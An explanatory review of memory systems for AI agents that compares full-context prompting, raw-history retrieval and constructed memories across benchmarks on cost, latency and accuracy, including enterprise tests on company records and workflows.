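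For each question, the program collects the best segments by embedding and by BM25. It then compares the question with every message in these segments and scores each segment by the average of its few best matches. If it averages the best two, a segment whose four messages have similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.75, and one with four vaguely related messages at 0.5 scores 0.5. Averaging all the messages would rank the second segment higher, at 0.5 against 0.45. The program combines the best-match score with BM25 and a cross-encoder's score, and gives the model the highest-scoring segments in full.

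Threader beat the best of seven other systems by 3.3% on LongMemEval with GPT-5 nano and by 6.8% with GPT-5 mini. On PersonaMem, whose sessions are much longer, it led by 4.5% and 7.3%. These are relative gains, so the differences in percentage points are smaller. Threader's classifier learned partly from LongMemEval's session boundaries, which may have helped it on that test. Five of the other systems were constructed memories and two were more elaborate retrieval systems, but none was a plain hybrid search of the raw history. The results support keeping the original messages but don't show that topic segments work better than ordinary chunks.

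For the sterilizer company, Threader would keep Dana's discount, its time limit and the reason for it in one segment. But the classifier only decides where one topic ends within a session and doesn't link segments from different days. Northgate's six renewal terms would still be spread across at least six segments, and a search for the renewal would have to find them all.

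## When is it enough to give the model the whole history?

Full context means putting the entire history in the prompt without any search. It is often the most accurate choice when the history is short and the model reads long texts well. As the history grows, cost and delay usually become problems before accuracy does, but a weak model can fail even on a history that fits easily in its context window.

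Giving the model the whole history also avoids fragmentation in retrieval, because no search has to select the pieces. All six conversations in which Northgate settled its renewal would be in the prompt, including the one about weekend repairs. The model could still overlook a line, but the result would not depend on a search for contract terms finding a remark about Saturdays.

### The first 30 to 150 conversations

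Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) at Salesforce tested this in *ConvoMem Benchmark* with 75,336 generated questions about simulated office workers, using histories of 2 to 300 conversations. About half of the questions need evidence from two to six messages. The team kept a question only if small models could reliably answer it from the relevant conversations alone, so most errors come from the length of the history or from a failed search.

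One study compared Mem0 with full context on three Google models: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro. On facts the user had stated, accuracy with full context fell from about 95% on short histories to 75–83% at 300 conversations. Mem0 scored 77.5% on short histories and stayed 15 to 25 points behind as they grew. The gap was wider on preferences, where full context scored 77–90% and Mem0 30–45%. It was also wide on unstated connections, such as remembering a user's broken ankle when suggesting weekend plans (63–82% against 25–45%). Full context was sometimes more than twice as accurate as Mem0, but only on these last two kinds of question.

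Mem0 also did much worse when an answer needed several messages. At 300 conversations, the scores on user facts were roughly:

| Messages needed | Full context | Mem0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 38% |
| 6 | 83% | 25% |

Fragmentation would produce this pattern, since Mem0 has to find every piece.

Pakhomov and colleagues conclude that full context works best for about the first 30 conversations and remains workable, though expensive, up to about 150. Beyond 300, they expect most companies to need retrieval. Full context was still far more accurate than Mem0 at 300 conversations, so the limits come from cost and delay. At that point it took about 23 seconds to answer, against 3 to 7 for Mem0, and each answer cost up to 95 times as much. The limits also depend on conversation length. The team estimates that an hour of chat a day produces 100,000 tokens in four weeks,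 so a million-token window would hold about 40 weeks of chat.

The paper's experiments don't fully support its subtitle, "Why Your First 150 Conversations Don't Need RAG". They compare full context with Mem0 but not with a plain search of the raw history, which usually beat Mem0 in the controlled studies.

The paper also tests a compromise in which a model reads the history in blocks of ten conversations and notes anything relevant to the question, then a second call answers from the notes. At 300 conversations, this method raised Flash's accuracy on unstated connections from 63.5% to 70.8% when the answer depended on one message, but lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 57.7% when the answer depended on two. Processing the blocks in parallel shortens the wait, but the model still has to read the entire history for every question.

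### How much depends on the model

At 300 conversations, on questions that needed six facts, Pro answered 89.4% correctly with full context, Flash 83.4% and Flash Lite 52.2%. The range is even wider on LongMemEval-S, where the histories are about 115,000 tokens long:

| Answering model | Full context | Raw-history retrieval in the same study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2% | 78.0% |
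| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 90.0% |

The top row is from Zhou and colleagues at the University of Queensland. The other rows are from He and colleagues' *Memory Tax* tests, using their two-round search. Luna was tested on only 100 of the 500 questions, so its 84.0% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points.

The 22.2% is partly because the Queensland team cut each history to its newest 100,000 tokens, which removed about an eighth of the text. But the model also scored only 24.4% on BEAM-100K, where the conversations are about 100,000 tokens long, so the cut removes little. With search, it scored 56.2%. Qwen3-30B-A3B evidently has trouble finding answers in long texts, although it can use the same information in a short one. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the smaller but newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 58.6% on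 LongMemEval-S.

Prompts and settings also matter. Huang et al. measured 83.2% for full context with Qwen3.5-27B, 15 points more than He et al. measured with its successor, Qwen3.6-27B. He et al. had switched off the model's extended reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

The clearest evidence that extra text lowers accuracy comes from comparing full context with oracle retrieval, which gives the model only the messages it needs. In He and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval-S, adding the rest of the history lowered accuracy by 15 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 16 for Qwen3.6-27B and 9 for Luna. On PersonaMem-v2, it lowered every model's accuracy by 26 to 29 points. The two-round search beat full context in seven of nine comparisons, and both exceptions were on MINT-Eval.

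Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MemMachine*, a paper from the company MemVerge, claim that memory beats full context on LoCoMo even though its conversations fit easily in the window. They explain that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. As evidence they cite the original LoCoMo paper, which tested models from 2024 or earlier. Their own results with newer models are mixed:

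| Test | Answering model | Full context | MemMachine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | GPT-5 mini | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| EpBench, questions about invented stories | GPT-5 mini | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| EpBench | GPT-4o mini | 50.1% | 71.4% |
| MRCR, working out which earlier passage is meant | GPT-5.2 | 32.3% | 79.6% |

On LoCoMo, full context leads by about 18 of 1,540 questions. On EpBench, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reverses the result. Newer models have therefore probably extended the length at which full context remains accurate, although MRCR shows that a strong model can still do badly on some tasks. ConvoMem's limits mainly reflect money and time, so a newer model raises them only if it is also cheap and fast. Pro, for instance, cost 3.7 times as much as Flash at 300 conversations and was only 2 to 6 points more accurate.

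### How many questions repay the cost of building?

*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026), a paper about a memory system modelled on neuroscience, compares full context with retrieval on LongMemEval-S. With full context, GPT-4o mini read 105,669 tokens per question and answered 52.2% correctly. With five retrieved messages, it read 963 tokens and answered 47.7% correctly. The retrieval test used a simple search program from the project instead of the full system, and Letta and Mem0 scored about the same when they also searched unedited messages. Full context had its largest leads on updated facts (11.1 points) and on questions that combine several sessions (6.5 points).

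Giving the model the whole history produces 4.5 more correct answers per 100 questions but uses 104,706 more tokens per question, or about 2.3 million extra tokens for each additional correct answer. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each additional correct answer would cost $2.33, which is little for a contract renewal but a lot for a routine question about opening hours.

These figures leave out the building of a memory. Let H be the tokens the model reads per question with full context, M the tokens it reads with a memory, and B the tokens used to build that memory. Suppose that all tokens cost the same. After n questions, full context has used nH tokens and the memory B + nM, so the memory is cheaper once

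n > B / (H − M)

If building the memory takes three readings of the history, B is 317,007 tokens. Dividing by 104,706 gives 3.03, so the memory uses fewer tokens in total from the fourth question on.

Some providers charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier prompt. Let c be the discounted price as a fraction of the normal one. If the first reading costs the full price and later ones cost c, the condition becomes

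n > (B − (1 − c)H) / (cH − M)

With c = 0.1, the result is 23.1, so the memory is cheaper from the 24th question. If the provider also applied the discount to the first reading, the memory would be cheaper from the 34th. The discount and the three readings are both assumptions. When cH is smaller than M, a memory that takes three readings to build never becomes cheaper. With c = 0.1 and M = 963, this applies to histories shorter than about 9,600 tokens.

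The discount depends on when the questions arrive. Servers often discard the stored computation between sessions, according to *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, June 2026), a study of the computing resources that memories use. Answering a clinic that writes in March and again in June would probably cost the full price both times, so the fourth question is the better estimate. A salesperson who asks 30 questions about Northgate in one afternoon would probably get the discount.

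Three readings is a low estimate for most constructed memories. He and colleagues recorded the tokens that 11 systems used to build memories of 100 LongMemEval-S histories with GPT-5.6 Luna. Dividing by the length of the histories gives between about 0.5 and 20 readings, with a median of about six. If answering takes as many tokens as in Bering's test, the effect is:

| Readings needed to build | Example | Memory is cheaper from, at full price | With repeated input at a tenth |
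| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | LightMem | 1st question | 1st question |
| 3 | Assumption above | 4th | 24th |
| 6 | MemoryOS | 7th | 57th |
| 20 | Mem-T | 21st | 211th |

Mem-T builds its store with a small model, so its tokens should cost less than the table assumes. Building a store can take far more tokens relative to the length of the history when the history is short. Mem0, for example, used more than 90 times as many tokens to build its store as the LoCoMo conversation contained. Raw-history retrieval needs only one pass by a small embedding model, so it is cheaper than full context from the start.

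### How long answering and building take

Omri and colleagues measured the delay on five histories of about 360,000 tokens, with 60 questions each. GPT-4.1 mini took about 38 seconds per question with full context. They report under 0.1 seconds for Mem0, but an average of 2.2 seconds over a wider set of tasks, so the lower figure probably covers only the wait before the answer begins. Memory systems can also be slow, as with SimpleMem, which averaged 18.4 seconds on the wider set because it plans its searches and repeats them.

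They then ran the systems on a single graphics processor with Qwen3-32B. The times and energy below cover building all five memories and answering all 300 questions:

| Method | Time | Energy | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 on the raw history | 16 minutes | 582 kJ | 47.0% |
| HippoRAG2 | 44 minutes | 1,339 kJ | 44.3% |
| Mem0 | 4.0 hours | 4,878 kJ | 32.0% |
| A-Mem | 11.8 hours | 14,864 kJ | 42.7% |
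| Letta | 14.4 hours | 15,429 kJ | 27.7% |

The table has no row for full context, presumably because 360,000 tokens don't fit in Qwen3-32B's window. Building one Mem0 memory used 1,050 kJ, or about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, which is nine times what BM25 used to process the same history and produce its 60 answers. The electricity is cheap, but each build also occupied the processor for about 48 minutes. Much of the processor's capacity was idle during a build, and ten Mem0 builds running at once finished 9.6 times as much work in the same time, so a company with many customers could share the hardware among them.

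The number of readings can also rise with the length of the history. As the history grew from 64,000 to a million tokens, Letta and A-Mem's token use for building the store grew faster than the history, because each write also searches and rereads the growing store. The time to search the finished store stayed nearly constant.

A memory that is slow to build can be out of date when the agent uses it. Omri and colleagues replayed tasks in which a new session started every five seconds and depended on earlier ones. When the agent used Mem0, A-Mem, SimpleMem or Letta and didn't wait for the memory to finish building, it sometimes answered from a store that lacked the latest session. Mem0 needed about 10 seconds to store a typical session, and some systems took more than 100 seconds on the slowest sessions. A clinic that sends a correction seconds after its first message might get an answer that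 ignores the correction.

Keeping the latest messages in the prompt avoids this delay. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest a similar split to save money, keeping recent conversations in full and using retrieval for older ones. For Northgate, the company could treat everything since the renewal talks began in January as recent, which would keep all six terms in the prompt until the contract is signed.

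## What do tests on company records and workflows show?

Most memory tests give the agent one history of conversations to search. But a company's information is spread across many systems, and much of it was never mentioned to the agent. For instance, the approval of Northgate's discount may be in an email, which a search of past conversations would miss.

### One invoice, five sources

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a purchasing process called purchase-to-pay. The paper comes from SAP Signavio, which makes software for managing business processes. In purchase-to-pay, an employee requests a purchase, the company orders from a supplier, the supplier delivers the goods and an invoice, and the company checks the invoice against the order before paying. One agent might handle the requests,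 another the invoices and a third the payments.

Suppose an invoice is higher than the order. What the invoice agent should do depends on several documents:

| Source | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Process diagram | A mismatch needs a clarification step |
| Operating procedure | The company accepts differences under €250 from preferred suppliers |
| Procurement policy | Any difference on medical equipment goes to the compliance department |
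| Manual for the company's business software | Where to look up a supplier's risk class |
| Help article | One subsidiary chooses the responsible specialist by plant, not by type of product |

If Northgate had these rules and a preferred supplier charged it €100 too much for a sterilizer, an agent that retrieved only the operating procedure would pay, even though the policy requires a compliance review of the invoice. The fragmentation is the same as in the renewal example, but across documents that different departments wrote for people to read. Giving each agent its own prompt and search makes it worse, since each may follow a different part of the rules. If the company lowers the limit from €250 to €100, somebody has to find every copy of the old figure.

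The proposed remedy is an organizational memory, one store of rules that all the agents share. A program breaks the documents into "process atoms", each containing a single rule, the situations it applies to, its purpose and its source. For example, an atom might contain the rule that every purchase request must name a valid cost centre, the department or budget that will pay. Each atom also has tags for the process, department and kind of object it concerns. Another program compares new atoms with existing ones to find duplicates and conflicts, and a person approves or rejects each change.

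An agent starts a task by describing the case. The search then filters the atoms by tag and selects the relevant ones from those that remain. The tags help distinguish the rules of different subsidiaries, which may have almost the same wording. An atom has fixed fields, like a record, but a model still has to interpret the text in its main fields.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested the idea on ten invented purchase requests. They wrote nine documents, five about procurement and four from other departments, which together contained 11 purchasing rules. The agent had to create a correct request or refuse one that broke a rule. Each model handled every request four times.

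| Access to the company's rules | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Search over chunks of the documents | 70% | 80% |
| Organizational memory | 88% | 95% |

The chunk search missed rules that don't resemble the request. When an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, the agent created the request anyway, because the cost centre rule was in a finance policy that doesn't mention notebooks. The organizational memory supplied that rule. Most of its errors were refusals of valid requests, caused by an atom whose stated scope was too broad.

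The memory beat the chunk search by only six or seven runs out of 40 per model. The chunk search was also a weak baseline, since it retrieved five chunks of about 600 characters each and used embeddings alone. The team left out an agent that reads all nine documents because it considered this unrealistic in a large company. But 11 rules fit easily in a prompt, so the test can't show whether the search would pick the right atoms out of thousands. It also didn't measure conflict detection, rule changes or human approval, which are the main reasons to want a governed memory. SAP Signavio has published the test data but not the code.

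### Computing over records and choosing the right one

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents without any memory use company systems. Their company, Eon, generates a fictional financial technology firm with 250 customers, 2,500 sales deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Agents read the data through simulated versions of seven business applications, including Salesforce for sales and Zendesk for support.

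In one set of 27 questions, the question or a company document states every rule needed for the answer. For example, the agent has to find the percentage of customers in each size class that have an open urgent ticket. It has to combine data from two systems and count, which is easy for an agent that can write and run a script.

The answers to eight further questions depend on a fact that neither the question nor any document states. One is about the service credit, a discount for poor service, that the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract record in Salesforce lists the credit as zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which Dovewood opened an urgent ticket, up to 15. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four months, so the right answer is the 15% maximum.

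Each agent answered the 27 questions once and the eight questions three times, which makes 24 runs:

| Model | Stated rules, no code (of 27) | Stated rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, no code (of 24) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not run | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
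| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running code greatly improved results when the rules were stated but made no difference when a fact was hidden. Sonnet 5 matched Fable 5.1 on the computable questions but got a third as many hidden facts right, so a model's skill at calculating is a poor guide to how well it can find out what the company agreed to.

The agents did best when somebody had stated the fact aloud. Fable 5.1 without code was right in all 12 of its runs on the four questions that depend on a remark in a call. But in two other questions the agent has to choose among similar records. In one, a customer received several renewal offers with different price increases and signed one of them. Each offer says how long its price holds, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. In the other, an old engineering plan stopped changing when a new one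 replaced it. All 12 agents together answered these two questions correctly once in 72 runs. (The paper's abstract says 84, but 12 agents with three runs on each of two questions make 72.)

The agents based on Fable 5.1 and Astra made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any of the others, between 7 and 17 on average, and never declined to answer. They probably found a plausible record and stopped looking. An agent could make the same mistake with Northgate's renewal if the 15% and 10% offers are both on file. Printing dates resolved most such conflicts in Murshed's test, but there the newest version was always the right one. For Northgate, the agent has to realize that it should compare an offer's expiry date with the date of the signature.

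These figures come from one generated company, and with 24 runs, the 95% interval for Fable's 75% is 55% to 88%. The promise to Dovewood is also somewhat artificial, because the program added it to the end of a call about something else. Nobody measured how well a person would do.

Gruenbaum and colleagues point out that the missing knowledge is small, consisting of things an employee learns in the first few weeks, such as which system holds the official sales forecast. They suggest putting these facts in a store for the agents and running the benchmark with and without it, but they haven't done so yet.

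### Messages, documents and images that change

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on corrections. It simulates 30 team projects, each based on a public paper or report. The teams share results and find and correct mistakes, and the old versions stay in the workspace. The 7,140 records include 4,231 Slack messages, 1,171 entries in the note-taking application Notion, 210 emails, and 1,415 slides, PDF pages and other images.

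For each of the 1,613 questions, an embedding model retrieves a fixed number of records, and the answering model reads them in order of time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the ten models tested, which didn't include GPT-6 or any Claude model:

| Type of question | Questions | 10 records | 50 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a stated fact | 268 | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Compare results | 212 | 47.2% | 67.5% |
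| Resolve a conflict between sources | 212 | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| Find the value at an earlier time | 212 | 32.5% | 56.1% |
| Recognise that the records have no answer | 87 | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| All eight types | 1,613 | 52.6% | 68.0% |

With 100 records, Sol reached 75.9%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in the search, which found only 41% of the needed evidence with ten records and 65% with 100. Keyword search and reranking helped a great deal in other tests, but this search used neither, so a better pipeline would probably score higher.

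Sol answered fewer questions when the information was fragmented across records. With ten records, it answered 83.3% of the questions that need a single text record, 51.5% of those that need several text records, and 27.5% of those that need several images.

Reading was also a problem in at least some cases. In one project, a deadline moved from 1 September to 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the previous one, it gave the new date. Lee and colleagues didn't run a test with the right records supplied, so it isn't clear how common such errors are.

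Larger search results affected models differently. Sol kept improving up to 100 records, while the small Qwen3.5-2B fell from 25.0% with 50 records to 22.2% with 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse at recognising unanswerable questions, dropping from 87.4% with ten records to 74.7% with 50, perhaps because larger results contain more text that looks like an answer.

Lee and colleagues work at two Korean universities and have no memory product in the comparison. But they tested retrieval from the original records, not a constructed memory, so the benchmark can't yet show whether one would keep track of the corrections better.

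### Checking a memory against the live system

An agent that works with the same systems every day could collect the kind of knowledge the Eon team describes. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tried this at Microsoft in *Grounding Agent Memory*. After each task, a separate agent called the curator reads the record of the task and updates a memory for later ones. An ordinary curator works only from what the first agent saw, but theirs can also query the live system with read-only access. It proposes a memory, checks it with a few queries, and saves, corrects or drops it. They call this environment-probing curation.

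The main test has 40 questions about a database whose structure the agent must work out for itself. After question 20, the benchmark renames tables and moves columns without warning. One memory written by the ordinary curator still included advice to use a table that no longer existed, but the probing curator had recorded the new name.

The agent may run up to 15 queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer after q queries earns

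r = 1 − q / 15

so a correct answer after two queries earns 0.87 and one after nine queries earns 0.40. These are the averages over five runs with GPT-5.4:

| Method | Correct answers | Total reward (of 40) | Queries per question | Cost of answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 39% | 8.60 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
| All earlier tasks in the prompt | 61% | 21.39 | 3.0 | $2.01 |
| Memory with ordinary curator | 70% | 20.00 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
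| Memory with probing curator | 73% | 22.60 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

Nearly all of the rise from 39% to 73% highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from having a memory at all. Probing added three points, about one question in 40, and the ordinary memory's result varied by more than that between runs. The saving in queries is more interesting. When asked how many office products had reviews but no listed attributes, the agent found the answer, 267, in nine queries with the ordinary memory and two with the probed memory. Without a memory, it ran seven queries and wrongly answered 188.

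The costs leave out the curator's work, including the probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether probing saves money overall.

The team also used 90 management consulting tasks spread over six document collections, with a similar reward. The published totals add up to 15.4 out of 90 points without memory, 30.6 with the ordinary memory and 34.0 with probing. Putting all the earlier tasks in the prompt scored 31.8, slightly more than the ordinary memory, but needed a much longer prompt.

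In both tests the curator receives the grade after each task, and in the database test it also receives the right answer, which one saved memory quotes. A support desk has no answer key, though corrections from staff could partly replace one. Probing works only for facts that the live system contains. The curator checks a memory when writing it, so if the fact changes the next day, the curator won't detect the change until a later task leads it back to that fact.

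### Rewriting follow-up questions

Motilal Oswal, an Indian financial services firm, built a memory called Scalaris for its own assistants. *Scalaris* (Gandhi, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the firm's customers write. A customer asks to compare Tata Steel and Hindalco, then asks which looks better for the long term, and a few messages later asks, "What are the downside risks?" The last question names no company, so a search for it could return text about unrelated risks.

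Scalaris therefore rewrites each question before searching. A model receives the current question qₜ and the recent conversation H, and produces a question that makes sense alone:

qₜ* = R(qₜ, H)

The model might rewrite the question as "What are the downside risks of Hindalco?", which works for both keyword search and embeddings. If the question is already complete, the model leaves it unchanged.

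This works only for references within a session. When the clinic writes in June, the recent conversation is empty, so the model can't link "the same thing" to error E-47.

The team also ran its customers' questions through Zep and Hindsight, another memory system, and reports that both often searched with the question as written and missed what it referred to. It gives no figures for this, and it didn't test Scalaris with the rewriting switched off. The public benchmarks don't test the rewriting either, because their questions are already complete.

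### Storing user messages and replies separately

The other main idea in Scalaris is to handle user messages and assistant replies differently. User messages go into a graph based on Graphiti. A model removes greetings from the assistant's replies and splits the rest into short statements that make sense on their own. The program searches these statements by embedding, keyword and fields such as names and dates.

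Gandhi and colleagues tested the four combinations on LongMemEval-S, with Qwen3-32B running the memory and GPT-4o answering:

| User messages | Assistant's replies | Correct answers | Tokens retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph | Graph | 76.2% | 5,532 |
| Short statements | Graph | 79.3% | 6,267 |
| Short statements | Short statements | 86.3% | 8,729 |
| Graph | Short statements | 92.2% | 4,116 |

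Taking the replies out of the graph made the biggest difference. Using a graph for the user's messages gave a smaller advantage of 5.9 points but also halved the amount of text.

By default, Scalaris searches replies only from the current session, because its team considers old replies rarely useful and, in finance, quickly outdated. The team changed this setting for the benchmarks, and a company that needs to look up its agent's earlier promises would have to do the same.

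The paper reports that Scalaris retrieves about a tenth as many tokens as Hindsight. Scalaris scored 92.2% on LongMemEval-S, 2.4 points below Hindsight's published result of 94.6%, which used 43,625 tokens per question. The paper calls 92.2% the best result to date based on a comparison with an earlier Hindsight score of 91.4%. The team took both Hindsight scores from Hindsight's developers and did not rerun the system. Scalaris was also clearly weaker on questions about what the assistant had said, with 47 of 56 correct (83.9%), compared with 96% to 98% for Hindsight.

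The claimed 36% rise in response quality comes from a test of the firm's own assistants. For each of 1,200 real customer questions, the team generated one answer with the whole memory and another with only the last few exchanges. GPT-4o scored both from 0 to 5 without being told which was which. The average was 4.33 with the whole memory and 3.18 without it, a ratio of about 1.36. In the second half of long sessions the gap was wider, 4.62 against 2.40.

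Memory evidently helps in these conversations, but the size of the gain is hard to trust. GPT-4o had access to the retrieved memory while grading and scored answers partly on how well they used it, which favours the version with memory. No customers rated the answers. The comparison also leaves out a plain search of the conversation, so the figure measures the value of having some memory rather than of this design.

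### Three kinds of memory on building projects

The test closest to independent evidence on memory for professional work comes from construction, where engineers describe a building in a digital model that lists its walls, doors, materials and quantities. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026; not the Du who wrote the survey) has 143 tasks in which the building model contains only part of the answer. For example, a user might mention a material's carbon emissions in one session and ask for the building's total weeks later, so the agent has to combine the remembered figure with quantities from the building model. Each task has about 28 earlier sessions.

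The team, from the Technical University of Munich and the construction software company Nemetschek, compared Mem0, Graphiti and a Markdown file that an agent edits. The team didn't build Mem0 or Graphiti, and mostly kept their default settings. Grok-4.3 both answered the questions and graded the answers. An expert agreed with its grades on 38 of 40 answers.

| Memory | Built from user messages and final replies | Built from user messages only |
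| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Markdown file | 17.6% | not tested |
| Graphiti | 21.0% | 42.7% |
| Markdown file with references to the messages | 24.5% | 54.4% |
| Mem0 | 32.4% | 52.4% |
| The messages themselves, in the prompt | 44.1% | 83.2% |

Putting the messages in the prompt beat every memory system in both columns. These histories are short (about 900 tokens per task for the user's messages, or 10,200 with the replies), and full context usually does best on short histories. The test does not include a plain search of the original messages, which would be the most useful comparison for longer histories.

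The memory systems failed mostly by returning incomplete information. Graphiti's results were on the right subject in 81.8% of tasks but covered the key facts in only 27.3%, because the graph split single specifications across several points and links. Mem0 covered the key facts in 49.3%. Telling Mem0 to keep exact quantities and units as separate facts slightly lowered its score, apparently because this broke the specifications into even smaller pieces. A similar template raised the Markdown file's score to about Mem0's level.

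The three memories tested both with and without the replies to the user scored 20 to 30 points higher when they stored only what the user wrote. Du and colleagues had planted all the important facts in user messages, so the replies could only distract. In a real company the replies contain quotes and promises, so the result supports the separation in Scalaris less than it seems to.

The ranking also depended on the answering model. When Gemini 3.5 Flash used the same stored memories, all three types scored higher, and the Markdown file overtook Mem0. Gemini searched Mem0 about eight times per task, while Grok searched it less than twice. Still, no memory type reached 60%.

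### The call for shared tests

SAP Signavio, Motilal Oswal and Microsoft each tested their own design, and their papers report no replication by an outside team. The teams behind the other three benchmarks have less of a stake in the outcome, but two of those benchmarks include no memory system. None of the six studies compares a constructed memory, a hybrid search of the original records and full context on the same company data. None follows a real business process to see whether a memory prevents wrong payments or missed contract terms.

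In *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation as a research problem in its own right. They propose shared benchmarks for agent memory and open test environments that companies would help build from realistic business scenarios. The paper is the joint statement of the speakers at the Olympia AI Data Infrastructure Summit, held in Crete on 4 and 5 November 2026 and supported by Huawei, which also develops MindMemOS.

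The example held up in the statement is BioASQ, a long-running competition in searching biomedical literature. More than 180 teams have taken part, and Tzitzikas and colleagues credit it with helping to bring automatic indexing into use at the US National Library of Medicine. They don't name a benchmark that could do the same for memory or set a date for one. Some material for such a benchmark is already available, since Eon has put its generated companies online and the memory developers could run their systems on them.
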